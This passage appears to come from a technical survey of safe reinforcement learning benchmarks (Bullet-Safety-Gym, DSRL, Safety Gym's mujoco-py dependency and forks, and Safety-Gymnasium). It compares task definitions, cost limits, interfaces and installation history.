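Ball replaces the 2017 point-mass and is probably easier to steer. Chow and colleagues describe the point-mass as "controlled via a pivot", which suggests that it had to turn before it could change course, while a policy can push Ball in any direction immediately. Bullet-Safety-Gym has no humanoid, so the ant is now the hardest ground robot to control.

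Each robot can do each task, which makes 16 environments with names such as `SafetyAntCircle-v0`. There are no difficulty levels. As in Safety Gym, the cost is in the `info` dictionary, and a builder class assembles the robot, the task and any obstacles.

| Task | Source that Gronauer credits | What earns reward | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Achiam and colleagues | Moving fast along a circle | Leaving the safe strip |
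| Gather | Duan and colleagues; Achiam and colleagues for the cost | Reaching apples | Touching bombs |
| Reach | Ray and colleagues | Approaching and entering a series of goals | Touching or crossing obstacles |
| Run | Chow and colleagues | Running along an avenue | Crossing the avenue's edges or going too fast |

Reach is a version of Safety Gym's Goal task. Some of its obstacles are solid, like pillars, and others let the robot pass through, like hazards. The main change is that Gronauer's robots detect obstacles with sensors that cast laser rays and give 24 readings, instead of with pseudo-lidar. If there is one ray per reading and the rays are evenly spaced around the robot, neighbouring rays are about half a metre apart at a distance of 2 metres. A smaller obstacle can then lie between them undetected, which is the problem pseudo-lidar was meant to avoid.

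Run comes only partly from Chow and colleagues. Their HalfCheetah-Safe task has a speed limit but no avenue, so Gronauer either added the avenue's edges or took them from somewhere else. A robot can pass through these edges, as it can through the boundary in Circle. Each robot also has its own speed threshold. Reward and cost conflict very sharply in this task. With every robot, plain TRPO ended up with a cost equal to more than 90% of the steps in a full episode.

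### One limit for episodes of different lengths

The length of an episode depends on the robot, but the cost limit mostly depends on the task:

| Robot | Steps per episode | Limit in Circle and Run | Limit in Gather | Limit in Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 250 | 25 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Car | 500 | 25 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Drone | 500 | 25 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Ant | 1,000 | 25 | 0.2 | 25 |

A limit of 25 therefore lets Ball spend 10% of its steps outside the safe strip in Circle, but Car and Drone only 5% and Ant 2.5%. Two robots with the same cost in the same task may therefore have behaved quite differently. In Circle, Run and Reach, Ant has the same limit and episode length as Ray and colleagues used in Safety Gym. The limits in Run are much stricter than the one in HalfCheetah-Safe, which allowed the robot to go too fast on a quarter of its steps.

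Gronauer's limits apply to undiscounted costs, while Achiam and colleagues defined theirs for discounted ones. To compare the two, we can convert the 2017 limits into actual violations, assuming that these are spread evenly over the episode:

| | 2017 | Bullet-Safety-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, point-mass or Ball | 9–11% of steps unsafe | 10% of steps unsafe |
| Circle, ant | 5% of steps unsafe | 2.5% of steps unsafe |
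| Gather, point-mass or Ball | One bomb per 145 steps | One bomb per 1,250 steps |
| Gather, ant | One bomb per 920 steps | One bomb per 5,000 steps |

The limit for Ball in Circle is five times the point-mass's old limit but allows about the same share of unsafe steps. The limit for Ant in Gather is still 0.2, but it now allows less than a fifth as many bombs per step.

### A wider strip in Circle

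Gronauer describes the robot in Circle as moving clockwise and credits Achiam and colleagues, whose formula rewards counter-clockwise motion. Reversing the direction doesn't change the task's difficulty, because the circle and the strip are mirror-symmetric. But a policy that had learned to circle in the original task would earn negative reward in the reversed one. Gronauer's report describes the reward in words, without a formula, so "clock-wise" may also just be a mistake.

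A more important change is probably the width of the safe strip. The task description doesn't give it, but Gronauer's scores suggest that the strip is wider than in the original task. TRPO, which ignores cost, ended with costs between 80 and 295 in the four Circle environments, or between a quarter and a third of the steps in a full episode. In the original task, 81% to 89% of the target circle lies outside the strip.

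If about 30% of the circle is unsafe, the edges of the strip must be roughly nine-tenths of the way from the centre to the circle. In 2017 they were at most three-tenths of the way out. Robots also take some safe steps on their way to the circle, which lowers the share of unsafe steps, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference for all four robots.

The rewards support the same conclusion. In the worked example for the original task, an ant that stayed completely safe kept only about 30% of its reward. In Gronauer's experiments, the best constrained algorithm with the ant earned 74% of TRPO's reward, with a cost of about 24 in 1,000 steps. When the strip is wide, the safe route cuts only a thin slice off each side of the circle, so the robot stays close to the path that earns the most reward.

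The ported task therefore has a tighter cost limit for the ant but seems to require giving up much less reward. An algorithm that does well in `SafetyAntCircle-v0` may do badly in the 2017 version.

### Longer episodes in Gather

Ball has 250 steps per episode in Gather, while the point-mass had 15. Unless the floor is also much larger, Ball has time to go around the bombs, so Gather tests perception and steering more than the trade-off between reward and safety. Gronauer's description doesn't give the number of apples and bombs or the reward for an apple, so the two versions can't be compared by their rewards.

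The longer episodes also make it harder to tell whether a policy meets the limit. Ball trains on batches of 32,000 steps, or 128 full episodes. At the limit of 0.2, a batch contains about 26 bomb hits, and chance typically shifts this number by about 5, or 20%. For Ant, a batch of 64,000 steps contains 64 full episodes and about 13 hits, which vary by about 28%. The corresponding figures in 2017, without discounting, were 5% for the point-mass and 16% for the ant.

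A Lagrangian version of TRPO did well in most of the suite but was weaker in Gather, perhaps partly because its multiplier depends on the measured cost, which a few chance collisions there can move well above or below the limit. Gronauer blames the sparse reward and cost signals more generally. The scores cover only the final policy, because Gronauer had in mind robots that train in simulation and must be safe once they leave it.

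### One package and three interfaces

After the move to PyBullet, the tasks no longer needed MuJoCo, but they still depended on Gym. Gronauer's original code expects Gym's old interface, in which `step` returns four items, so someone had to adapt the package when Gym changed `step` and `reset`.

Gronauer did little of this work. Ecosyste.ms' *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a directory entry for the original repository, lists only five commits (recorded changes to the code) and dates the last upload to 7 July 2023. The project's instructions now open with the status "Archive" and a note that the code is provided as is. They refer users who want maintained software to Safety-Gymnasium and safe-control-gym. GitHub's archive setting was still off when Ecosyste.ms recorded it, so a user who skips the instructions could miss the change in status.

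Zuxin Liu, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, maintains a fork of the code. The package that users get when they run `pip install bullet-safety-gym` comes from this fork and not from Gronauer's repository. According to PyPI's *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, the download page for version 1.4.0, the fork supports three interfaces:

| Code | Interface | Items returned by `step` |
|---|---|---|
| `old_api` branch | Gym 0.23.1 | 4 |
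| `gym-v26` branch | Gym 0.26 or later | 5 |
| Main version | Gymnasium 0.26.3 or later | 5 |

Version 1.1.0 of the fork's main version still required Gym 0.26, and a later release switched to Gymnasium. The instructions are not entirely consistent, since further down they give 0.20.0 as the Gym version for the old branch, a separate line of development within the same repository.

The fork also changed at least one task. Liu set the frame skip in Drone's Run task to 2 to make training more stable, according to the release notes reprinted in Safety CLI's *bullet safety gym*. The engine repeats each action for that many physics steps, so the setting affects how finely the policy can control the drone and how much simulated time an episode covers. The environment is still called `SafetyDroneRun-v0`, so two papers can report scores under the same name for tasks that behave differently.

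DepScope's *bullet-safety-gym* page still lists version 1.4.0 as the latest release. It reports about 300 downloads a week and gives the package 0 out of 25 points for maintenance.

### A second use as recorded data

People who still use the suite's tasks often work with recorded data. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed collection of past episodes and never acts in the environment during training. This suits safety research because the agent causes no new accidents while it learns, although someone must first collect the data.

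Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, released such data for 38 tasks under the name DSRL. The first author, Zuxin Liu, also maintains the fork. Eight of the tasks come from Bullet-Safety-Gym: Circle and Run, each with all four robots. They account for 14,498 of roughly 75,000 recorded episodes. The benchmark leaves out Gather and Reach, which make up the other half of Gronauer's environments.

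The researchers made the data by training agents in the simulators under many different cost limits, which produced both cautious and reckless episodes. They then removed episodes with nearly the same total reward and cost as others. The data therefore contains many trade-offs between reward and safety, and an offline algorithm has to learn which ones fit the limit it is given.

DSRL scores are not comparable with Gronauer's, even for tasks with the same name. Gronauer divides an algorithm's reward by TRPO's. DSRL rescales the reward so that the lowest recorded in the task is 0 and the highest is 100. DSRL also tests each algorithm under several cost limits, while Gronauer uses one limit per environment.

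Researchers were still using these datasets in 2025 and 2026. They appear in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). All four papers list Bullet-Safety-Gym as one of DSRL's three sources, along with Safety-Gymnasium and the driving simulator MetaDrive.

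Some of these descriptions seem to come from researchers who know the suite mainly through DSRL. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision* presents it as an extension of Safety-Gymnasium, although Safety-Gymnasium came out a year later. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* credits it with "expanded multi-agent configurations", although each environment has a single robot and Gronauer leaves multi-agent learning to future work. This error probably comes from the DSRL paper, which says the suite has "more agents", meaning more types of robot.

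Keswani, Kumar and colleagues used DSRL to test an algorithm that assesses safety state by state (*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, November 2026). Like an earlier method by Zheng and colleagues, it replaces a cost of 0 with −1 and any positive cost with 25, then learns to estimate the worst value ahead of each state. Where the estimate is negative, the robot should be able to avoid every future violation, and the algorithm trains the policy to earn more reward. Elsewhere it trains the policy to reduce violations. In Circle, for example, the algorithm estimates whether the robot can still avoid leaving the strip, whereas Gronauer's cost limit only restricts how many steps the robot spends outside it.

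## How Safety Gym's dependence on mujoco-py led to forks

Unlike Bullet-Safety-Gym, Safety Gym requires users to install MuJoCo and OpenAI's Python binding for it, mujoco-py. The binding must be version 2.0.2.7 exactly, which according to Ji and colleagues dates from 12 October 2019, about six weeks before Safety Gym came out. As other software changed, Safety Gym became harder to install and to combine with newer code, and some researchers who wanted its tasks made their own versions.

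### Where Safety Gym uses the binding

Two files do most of the work in Safety Gym. `world.py` builds the simulated world, and `engine.py` runs the task. The original `engine.py` on GitHub imports mujoco-py in its first few lines, and so does the copy that zifanwu published with a newer algorithm. In that copy, the two files have about 2,060 lines and use the binding at every stage of an episode:

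| Stage | What the code does | What it uses from mujoco-py |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Writes a text description of the robot and objects, then turns it into a simulation | `load_model_from_xml`, `MjSim` |
| Stepping | Sets the motor commands and advances the physics ten times | `sim.data.ctrl`, `sim.step` |
| Reward | Reads the positions of the robot and the goal | `get_body_xpos` |
| Cost | Goes through the list of contacts and looks up which parts are touching | `sim.data.contact`, `geom_id2name` |
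| Rendering | Draws the scene, with coloured markers for the lidar readings | `MjViewer`, `MjRenderContextOffscreen` |

OpenAI's *API reference* for mujoco-py describes an `MjSim` object as a running simulation together with its state. Engine, the class that runs Safety Gym's tasks, creates a new `MjSim` for every episode, so a training run of 10 million steps creates about 10,000.

Costs for solid objects depend most directly on mujoco-py. To check whether the robot has hit a pillar, Engine gets all current contacts from mujoco-py, converts each touching part's ID number into a name, and looks for a pair where one name starts with "pillar" and the other belongs to the robot. Hazard costs are simpler because Engine only has to measure a distance.

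One of the task's rules depends on a mujoco-py error type. If mujoco-py raises a `MujocoException` during a physics step, Engine ends the episode with a reward of −10 and records a `cost_exception` of 1, but leaves out the usual total cost. An example agent in zifanwu's copy counts a missing cost as 0, so it would record the crash as a safe step. Anyone who replaces mujoco-py has to find another way to detect such errors and decide what cost to assign them.

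Safety Gym's developers had already worked around a gap in mujoco-py by writing their own function for reading sensors. They left a comment in `world.py` as a reminder to remove the function once a new version of mujoco-py included a fix. Both are still in zifanwu's copy, whose licence is dated 2024.

### A download, a compiler and a key

Safety Gym required users to install MuJoCo first, in the folder where mujoco-py looked for it. The installation script in zifanwu's copy downloads MuJoCo 2.0 from the website of Roboti, MuJoCo's original developer, and puts it in a folder called `mujoco200`.

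Safety Gym's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reprints, refer users to mujoco-py's documentation for help installing MuJoCo. OpenAI has since updated that documentation, which now describes how to download MuJoCo 2.1 into a folder called `mujoco210`. Someone who follows both sets of instructions gets MuJoCo 2.1 and a binding made for 2.0.

The next obstacle is compilation, the translation of source code into a program that the computer can run. OpenAI's setup file makes the user's computer compile mujoco-py during installation, so the outcome depends on that computer's compiler and graphics libraries. Apple's default compiler lacks a feature that mujoco-py needs. OpenAI suggests that Mac users install another compiler and two libraries, then set nine environment variables that tell the computer where to find them.

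Users also shared their own fixes. In a GitHub discussion about macOS Catalina, one user posted commands that remove versions 7 and 9 of the GCC compiler and install version 8. PyTorch's guide recommends installing mujoco-py from its source code, because users may have to edit the code to render on a graphics card.

When Safety Gym came out, MuJoCo also required a licence, so users had to obtain a key file and store it where the software could find it. The installation script for garage, another reinforcement-learning toolkit, required the file's location. DeepMind later made MuJoCo free, and OpenAI's instructions for version 2.1 don't include a key. But zifanwu's copy still uses MuJoCo 2.0, so its script downloads a key file.

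On Safety Gym's GitHub *Issues* page, users reported errors in building mujoco-py on 25 December 2019, 34 days after the release, and again in December 2021. In April 2024, another user could not load a world and asked whether Safety Gym was available on Windows. OpenAI had dropped Windows support from mujoco-py in version 2.0.2.0, so the later version that Safety Gym requires did not officially support Windows.

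### From release to archive

MuJoCo became easier to obtain just as work on mujoco-py was coming to an end:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 October 2019 | Date of mujoco-py 2.0.2.7, the version that Safety Gym requires |
| 21 November 2019 | OpenAI releases Safety Gym |
| October 2021 | DeepMind buys MuJoCo and makes it free; version 2.1 comes out on the 18th |
| 19 November 2021 | OpenAI publishes mujoco-py 2.1.2.14, still the latest version |
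| May 2022 | DeepMind releases MuJoCo's source code |
| 2 April 2023 | Last recorded upload to Safety Gym's repository |
| 10 December 2023 | Last recorded upload to mujoco-py's repository |
| May 2026 | OpenAI archives mujoco-py's repository |

OpenAI adapted mujoco-py to MuJoCo 2.1, but not to any later version. Ji and colleagues describe the binding as in maintenance, meaning that users could expect bug fixes and minor updates. OpenAI later changed its status to "Deprecated" and now refers new users to the official Python bindings, which MuJoCo's developers maintain. The deprecation notice is in the repository, so OpenAI must have added it by the last upload in December 2023.

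Ecosyste.ms recorded the mujoco-py repository as open on 10 May 2026 and as archived on 30 May, with 427 open issues. The archiving came more than two years after the last upload, so it mainly confirmed that work had stopped.

Safety Gym's own notice reads "Archive (code is provided as-is, no updates expected)". By the same reasoning, it dates from April 2023 at the latest. OpenAI also archived the companion code for the learning algorithms, according to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents* page. That code is in a separate repository, so repeating the original experiments meant getting two unmaintained projects to work together.

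### A new interface above the task code

Safety Gym also depends on Gym, which changed independently of MuJoCo. In version 0.26, Gym's maintainers redefined the calls between agent and environment, and Gymnasium uses the new form:

| Call | What Safety Gym returns | What the new interface returns |
|---|---|---|
| `reset` | Observation | Observation, information |
| `step` | Observation, reward, done, information | Observation, reward, terminated, truncated, information |

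Code written for the new interface fails as soon as it starts an episode in Safety Gym. It assigns the result of `reset` to two variables, but in PointGoal1 `reset` returns a single list of 60 sensor readings, so Python stops with an error.

Adding a second item to `reset` is easy. Splitting `done` into termination and truncation takes more thought, because Engine uses it for four different events:

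- The episode has reached its time limit.
- The physics engine has reported an error.
- Engine cannot find room for a new goal.
- The robot has reached the goal in a task that stops after one.

The time limit is a truncation, and reaching the only goal is a termination. An episode that ends because there is no room for a new goal is harder to classify, since it stops before the time limit but the robot has neither failed nor finished its task.

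The choice affects learning because many algorithms estimate how much reward will follow each step. That estimate should be zero after a termination, but not after a truncation, when the robot could have gone on earning reward. If an algorithm treats the time limit as a termination, it learns to predict no further reward from wherever the robot was when time ran out. The old interface reports both cases as `done`, so zifanwu's training code marks the last step of each training episode as not done.

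Even before this change, Gym and Safety Gym required different versions of mujoco-py, so a researcher who wanted to run Gym's robots and Safety Gym's tasks in one installation needed both. Safety Gym required the binding for MuJoCo 2.0. In a GitHub discussion around the time of Gym 0.18, Gym's maintainers recalled that they had tried MuJoCo 2.0 and decided that fixing everything it broke was not worth the effort. Their automatic builds included MuJoCo only for Python 3.6 and 3.7, not for 3.8 or 3.9.

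### Copies with looser requirements

By early 2024, Safety Gym had 135 forks on GitHub. The count includes forks that nobody has changed and excludes copies inside other projects, so it is not the number of repaired versions.

zifanwu's copy belongs to the second group. It comes from the repository for CVPO, an earlier algorithm, which belongs to Zuxin Liu, who also maintains the fork of Bullet-Safety-Gym. The copy keeps mujoco-py 2.0.2.7 but accepts any version of Gym and NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical work. This gives users more freedom, but it also lets the installer choose an incompatible version. Gym's final requirements on GitHub set only a minimum for NumPy, 1.18.0, and that release of Gym already has the new interface. The copy's `reset` and `step` functions still have the old one.

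The more important changes are in the tasks. zifanwu's stated reason for using the CVPO version is to make training faster. Episodes in these experiments last 400 steps instead of 1,000, and by default every episode starts from the same layout. The objects differ too:

| Task | Safety Gym | zifanwu's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, level 2 | 10 hazards and 10 vases | 10 hazards and 8 vases; the episode ends at the first goal |
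| Button, level 2 | More hazards and gremlins than at level 1 | 11 hazards and no gremlins |
| Push, level 1 | 2 hazards, and 1 pillar without a cost | 4 hazards, and 5 pillars with a cost |

Fixed layouts bring back a weakness of the circle task, because a policy can memorize one route. In the copy's Button tasks, for example, the buttons and hazards are always in the same places. The second level of Button also has no gremlins, so standing still is safe again.

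The copy's environments keep their original names, including the version number, even though `Safexp-PointPush1-v0` has one harmless pillar in OpenAI's version and five that incur a cost in the copy. zifanwu reports having run all the competing algorithms in the copy, so the comparison between them is fair. But those scores can't be compared with results from the original Safety Gym, because the tasks are different.

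The copy also includes OpenAI's file of reference scores, unchanged. Researchers can use these scores, which come from ordinary PPO, to put results from different tasks on a common scale. For PointPush1, the file lists a reward of 3.114 and a cost of 47.804. OpenAI measured these values over 1,000 steps and with fewer obstacles than the copy has, so they are the wrong reference for results from the copy.

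### Changing the interface or the binding

Another option is to keep mujoco-py and change only the interface above it, as the Farama Foundation has done for the older versions of its own robotics tasks. According to Farama's *Installation* page, the newest versions use the official binding, but users can install mujoco-py separately to run the old ones. Users can therefore still repeat earlier experiments, but they have to install a deprecated binding to do so.

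This would have been the smallest repair to Safety Gym. The physics engine, contacts and layouts could have stayed the same, and old scores would probably have remained comparable. But the repair would not have helped users who could not install mujoco-py.

Moving to the official binding removes that obstacle, but it means rewriting much of the code that builds worlds, checks contacts and draws the scene. The drawing code, for example, can't be converted just by renaming functions. Safety Gym draws each frame itself and adds its own markers through mujoco-py's viewer. The official package has a different viewer, and according to MuJoCo's documentation, its `launch` function blocks the user's code while the window is open.

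Safety-Gymnasium took this route, as did a smaller project, *mjx-safety-gym*. According to its PyPI page, it rebuilds Safety Gym on MJX, a version of MuJoCo that can run many simulations at once on a graphics card. This replaces some of the old installation requirements with new ones. The project requires Python 3.11 or later, and camera images also require Linux and an Nvidia card.

GUARD, a larger derivative from 2023, does more than repair Safety Gym and offers a wider choice of robots, tasks and constraints. Such additions make a suite more useful for new work, but researchers can't use it to reproduce an old Safety Gym score unless the original tasks remain available unchanged.

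### A robotic arm that did not fit

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm*, Kovač and Farkaš (2023) describe trying to extend Safety Gym. They were interested in robots that work alongside people, and Safety Gym has no arm. They first planned to import Reacher, a simplified arm from OpenAI Gym, which they expected to fit because both suites use MuJoCo.

Kovač and Farkaš tried to use Safety Gym but ran into "various technical problems", in particular its many dependencies and its need for old versions of Python and TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. They then tried to connect it to CoppeliaSim, a robot simulator, but ran into incompatibilities there too. They instead used panda-gym, an existing set of robot-arm tasks on PyBullet, and added an obstacle in front of the target. They chose PyBullet partly because it was open source and had good documentation and many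 examples.

Kovač and Farkaš do not name mujoco-py, although people who blame the binding often have cases like this in mind. TensorFlow is not among the requirements in zifanwu's copy of Safety Gym, so the trouble with it more likely came from OpenAI's separate code for the algorithms, which Kovač and Farkaš also wanted to use and which a better binding would not have fixed.

Their new task did produce results. They compared ordinary PPO with a Lagrangian version, using two ways of controlling the arm:

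| What the policy controls | Average cost with PPO | Average cost with Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the arm's tip | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| Angles of seven joints | 23.8 | 17.0 |

The Lagrangian version reduced the cost by about 30% in both cases but took longer to learn. It is unclear whether it satisfied a constraint, because Kovač and Farkaš give no cost limit for a whole episode. They use d for the cost limit in their formula but define it as 1 when the arm hits the obstacle and 0 otherwise, which is the cost of a single step.

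Kovač and Farkaš call their PyBullet runs pilot experiments. Training lasted at most 200,000 steps, compared with 10 million in OpenAI's reference runs for Safety Gym's Point and Car robots. The arm task also has none of Safety Gym's hazards or random layouts. Moving to PyBullet gave Kovač and Farkaš a working experiment, but its scores cannot be compared with anyone's results from Safety Gym.

### How far the binding was to blame

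The evidence that mujoco-py caused installation problems is strong. Two of the errors on Safety Gym's issues page arose while users were building mujoco-py. The first came about a month after Safety Gym's release, when the required version of mujoco-py was less than three months old, so neglect cannot explain it. A package that compiles itself against a separately downloaded, licensed program was always likely to fail on some computers.

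Other projects that depended on the same binding survived. OpenAI Gym's *MuJoCo* documentation shows that Gym's robot tasks still needed mujoco-py after DeepMind had bought the engine. Their maintainers later wrote new versions for the official binding, and Farama did the same for its robotics tasks. Safety Gym had no one to do this work. OpenAI did not raise the required version of mujoco-py to 2.1, although the newer binding kept basic calls such as `load_model_from_path` and `sim.step` and worked with a version of MuJoCo that needed no license key. The change might have been small, but someone would have had to test it.

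Even without mujoco-py, Safety Gym would have had to adapt to Gym's new interface, as Bullet-Safety-Gym did.

Removing the mujoco-py binding does not remove the risk of incompatible versions. Safety-Gymnasium requires exact versions of six packages, and its instructions warn that one of them, pygame, prevents it from working with Python 3.11. DepScope still counts about 16,000 downloads of mujoco-py a week. Automated systems may account for many of these, and some downloads may not lead to a working installation, but the number suggests that plenty of people still get the old binding to run.

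Safety Gym was difficult to install and took a lot of work to repair because it depended on mujoco-py, and these problems remained because OpenAI did not maintain it. An active team could have fixed the interface in a few places and moved to the official binding over a longer period, giving new version numbers to any tasks whose behaviour changed. OpenAI did neither, so other researchers had to choose their own repairs, and some also changed the tasks.

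## Safety-Gymnasium: what the replacement kept and changed

Ji and colleagues at Peking University rebuilt Safety Gym on maintained software to fix its installation problems. They also added tasks from other papers, and presented the result, Safety-Gymnasium, at NeurIPS in 2023. Its robots, tasks and obstacles resemble those in Safety Gym, but some robots move differently.

### New layers under the old tasks

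| Layer | Safety Gym | Safety-Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | MuJoCo 2.0 | MuJoCo 2.3.0 |
| Binding | mujoco-py 2.0.2.7 | MuJoCo's own Python package |
| Interface | Gym | Gymnasium, with an extra item for cost |
| Task code | One class, Engine, with a list of settings | A class for each task, built on a shared class |

Safety-Gymnasium replaced mujoco-py, so users no longer had to compile a binding against a separately downloaded engine. The other large change is in the task code. In Safety Gym, the Engine class computed every cost. In Safety-Gymnasium, according to the *BaseTask* documentation, each kind of object computes its own cost and the shared BaseTask class combines the results. To make a new task, a user writes a class that inherits from BaseTask and adds objects to it, which Ji and colleagues estimate takes about 100 lines of code.

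Safety-Gymnasium also fixed some faults in Safety Gym. For example, Safety Gym's ray-traced lidar could miss low objects, though this should not have affected benchmark scores because the benchmark tasks use pseudo-lidar.

Ji and colleagues report that Safety-Gymnasium draws images on a CPU twice as fast as Safety Gym. They don't describe the computer, image size or scenes they tested, so it is hard to know how widely the figure applies. Faster drawing mainly helps agents that learn from camera images, since agents that use lidar can train without any drawing. The gain also depends on how much of the training time drawing takes. If it takes half, doubling its speed shortens the run by a quarter.

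Rendering can still fail on servers. The suite's instructions for fixing this are to change a setting and install two more graphics packages. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PKU-Alignment/safety-gymnasium issues and pull requests* lists several questions and bug reports about rendering.

### One step in both suites

The new `step` function returns the cost as a separate item:

```
# Safety Gym
obs, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
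cost = info['cost']

# Safety-Gymnasium
obs, reward, cost, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

Take the earlier example from PointGoal1, in which the robot moves 2 centimetres closer to the goal and has just entered a hazard. The two calls would return:

| Item | Safety Gym | Safety-Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 60 numbers | 60 numbers |
| Reward | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cost | 1.0, inside `info` | 1.0 |
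| End of episode | `done` = False | `terminated` = False, `truncated` = False |

An algorithm written for standard Gymnasium stops with an error because it receives six items instead of five. A researcher can still ignore the cost, but is less likely to do so by accident than in Safety Gym.

The disadvantage of returning cost as an extra item is that ordinary Gymnasium tools stop working too. Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* advertises "near zero migration cost" for people who know Gymnasium, which is optimistic given this incompatibility. The GitHub user liuzuxin, evidently Zuxin Liu, who maintains the fork of Bullet-Safety-Gym, asked the developers to support the standard interface by removing cost from the returned items.

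The developers kept the six items that `step` returns but added converters to and from the standard five-item format. They also registered a second name for each environment. For example, `SafetyPointGoal1Gymnasium-v0` is the same task as `SafetyPointGoal1-v0`, but its `step` function returns the standard five items and puts the cost back in `info`.

### What the new suite inherited

Safety-Gymnasium keeps Safety Gym's three robots (Point, Car and Doggo), three tasks (Goal, Button and Push) and five unsafe elements. Goal's levels are unchanged. Safety-Gymnasium adds two robots and the Circle task, so five robots, four tasks and three levels now give 60 navigation environments. As in Safety Gym, level 0 has no cost, which leaves 40 environments with a constraint.

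Safety-Gymnasium changes the treatment of cost less than Ji and colleagues suggest. They criticise Safety Gym for reducing every cost to 0 or 1, so that a robot that nudges a vase incurs the same cost as one that sends it flying. They argue that an algorithm could learn more from graded costs. Yet Safety-Gymnasium's `constrain_indicator` setting, which is on by default, still reduces each cost to 0 or 1.

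The graded rule is still there for anyone who switches that setting off. Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom*, the documentation page for fixed objects, gives the cost of a hazard as

cost = k × (radius − distance from the centre)

where k is a scale factor. With k = 1, a robot 0.15 metres from the centre of a hazard with a radius of 0.2 gets a cost of 0.05. No single step inside that hazard could cost more than 0.2, so a cost limit of 25 would allow at least 125 unsafe steps. The default avoids this problem, because an unsafe step still costs 1 and the usual limit keeps roughly its old meaning.

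It is unclear whether Safety-Gymnasium supports Run, a task in which a robot crosses the map from a random starting direction. The paper lists it as supported, but the project's current list of environments and the documentation's menu both omit it.

Safety-Gymnasium did not bring back the Gather task. In the project's instructions, Ji and colleagues explain how to build a custom task, using an example that puts two apples on the floor. Someone could recreate Gather from that example, but would have to write the reward rule and choose the settings, and so might add another version to those in circulation.

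### Circle with walls that stop nothing

Safety-Gymnasium turns Circle back into a safety task. The first level has two boundary markers called sigwalls, one on each side of the centre, and the second level has four, which enclose a square. They look like walls, but the robot can pass through them.

The paper prints the reward formula from 2017. Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle*, the documentation page for the task, gives a slightly different one:

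reward = (−u·y + v·x) / r_agent / (1 + |r_agent − r_circle|)

Here u and v are the robot's speeds in the x and y directions, r_agent is its distance from the centre, and r_circle is the radius of the target circle. The division by r_agent is new, and it means that a robot moving at speed 1 on the target circle earns 1 per step whatever the circle's size, while the 2017 ant earned 10. The trade-off between reward and safety changes much less. With the 2017 ant's dimensions, the long safe loop would keep about 34% of the full reward instead of 30%.

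At the first level, each step beyond either wall incurs a cost of 1, as in 2017. At the second level, going too far in the y direction counts as well. The *Geom* page describes the cost as 1 when the robot crosses a wall from inside to outside, but the published scores rule out a single cost per crossing. With Point, ordinary PPO had an average cost of about 203. A robot that follows the circle crosses outwards twice per lap, so at one cost per crossing it would have needed about 100 laps in a 500-step episode.

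PPO's costs also help to work out two other things about the task, the length of the episodes and the position of the walls:

| Robot | Cost with two walls | Cost with four walls | Episode length that fits | Unsafe steps, two walls | Unsafe steps, four walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 203 | – | 500 | 41% | – |
| Car | 209 | 402 | 500 | 42% | 80% |
| Racecar | 397 | 831 | 1,000 | 40% | 83% |
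| Ant | 420 | 736 | 1,000 | 42% | 74% |

According to the documentation, every episode lasts 500 steps. But a cost of 831 is impossible in 500 steps if each step costs at most 1. If Racecar and Ant had 1,000 steps while Point and Car had 500, all four robots spent about the same share of their time outside the two walls. (Doggo's costs also fit 1,000 steps, although its results for the two levels look swapped.) The experiments therefore probably used a mixture of episode lengths, which could also explain why several constrained algorithms earned about 1.7 times as much reward as PPO with Point and Car, even though PPO was free to ignore the walls.

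The shares of unsafe steps suggest that the walls are about four-fifths of the way from the centre to the target circle, or slightly closer in, since a robot takes some safe steps before it reaches the circle. In 2017 the boundaries were at most three-tenths of the way out. As in Bullet-Safety-Gym, the port seems to have made Circle much easier. A robot can now avoid all cost by driving in a circle with about four-fifths of the target's radius. If the target's radius were 2 metres, the robot would keep about 71% of the reward. The 2017 ant kept less than 4% on the largest circle that fitted inside its strip.

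A person watching the simulation can see the walls, but the robot's lidar does not detect them. In Circle, its 16 readings cover only the target circle. The highest reading gives the distance to the centre, and a compass-like magnetometer helps the robot work out which side of the centre it is on. It still has to learn from experience where the cost begins. Only the robot's starting position and direction change between episodes, so it can memorise one route, as in 2017.

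### Speed limits with a threshold

The suite also includes six speed-limit tasks, with the same standard robots that Zhang, Vuong and Ross had used. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* gives the rule:

cost = 1 if speed > threshold, and 0 otherwise

The ant's threshold is 2.6222 metres per second. An ant that runs at 2 metres per second in both the x and y directions has a total speed of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, so that step has a cost of 1. The cost would still be 1 if the ant ran twice as fast. HalfCheetah-Safe uses the same kind of rule, whereas Zhang, Vuong and Ross used the speed itself as the cost. With a cost limit of 25 and a full episode of 1,000 steps, the ant may exceed the threshold on up to 2.5% of its steps.

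The main text of the Safety-Gymnasium paper also describes the cost as the robot's speed, but the appendix and the documentation both give the threshold rule. A reader who rebuilt the task from the main text alone would implement a different cost.

Safety-Gymnasium's developers set each threshold at half the top speed that PPO reached after a million training steps. The thresholds changed considerably between the first version of the tasks and the second:

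| Robot | Threshold in v0 | Threshold in v1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 | +98% |
| Ant | 2.575 | 2.622 | +2% |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 | −40% |
| Walker2d | 1.708 | 2.342 | +37% |
| HalfCheetah | 2.880 | 3.210 | +11% |
| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 | +371% |

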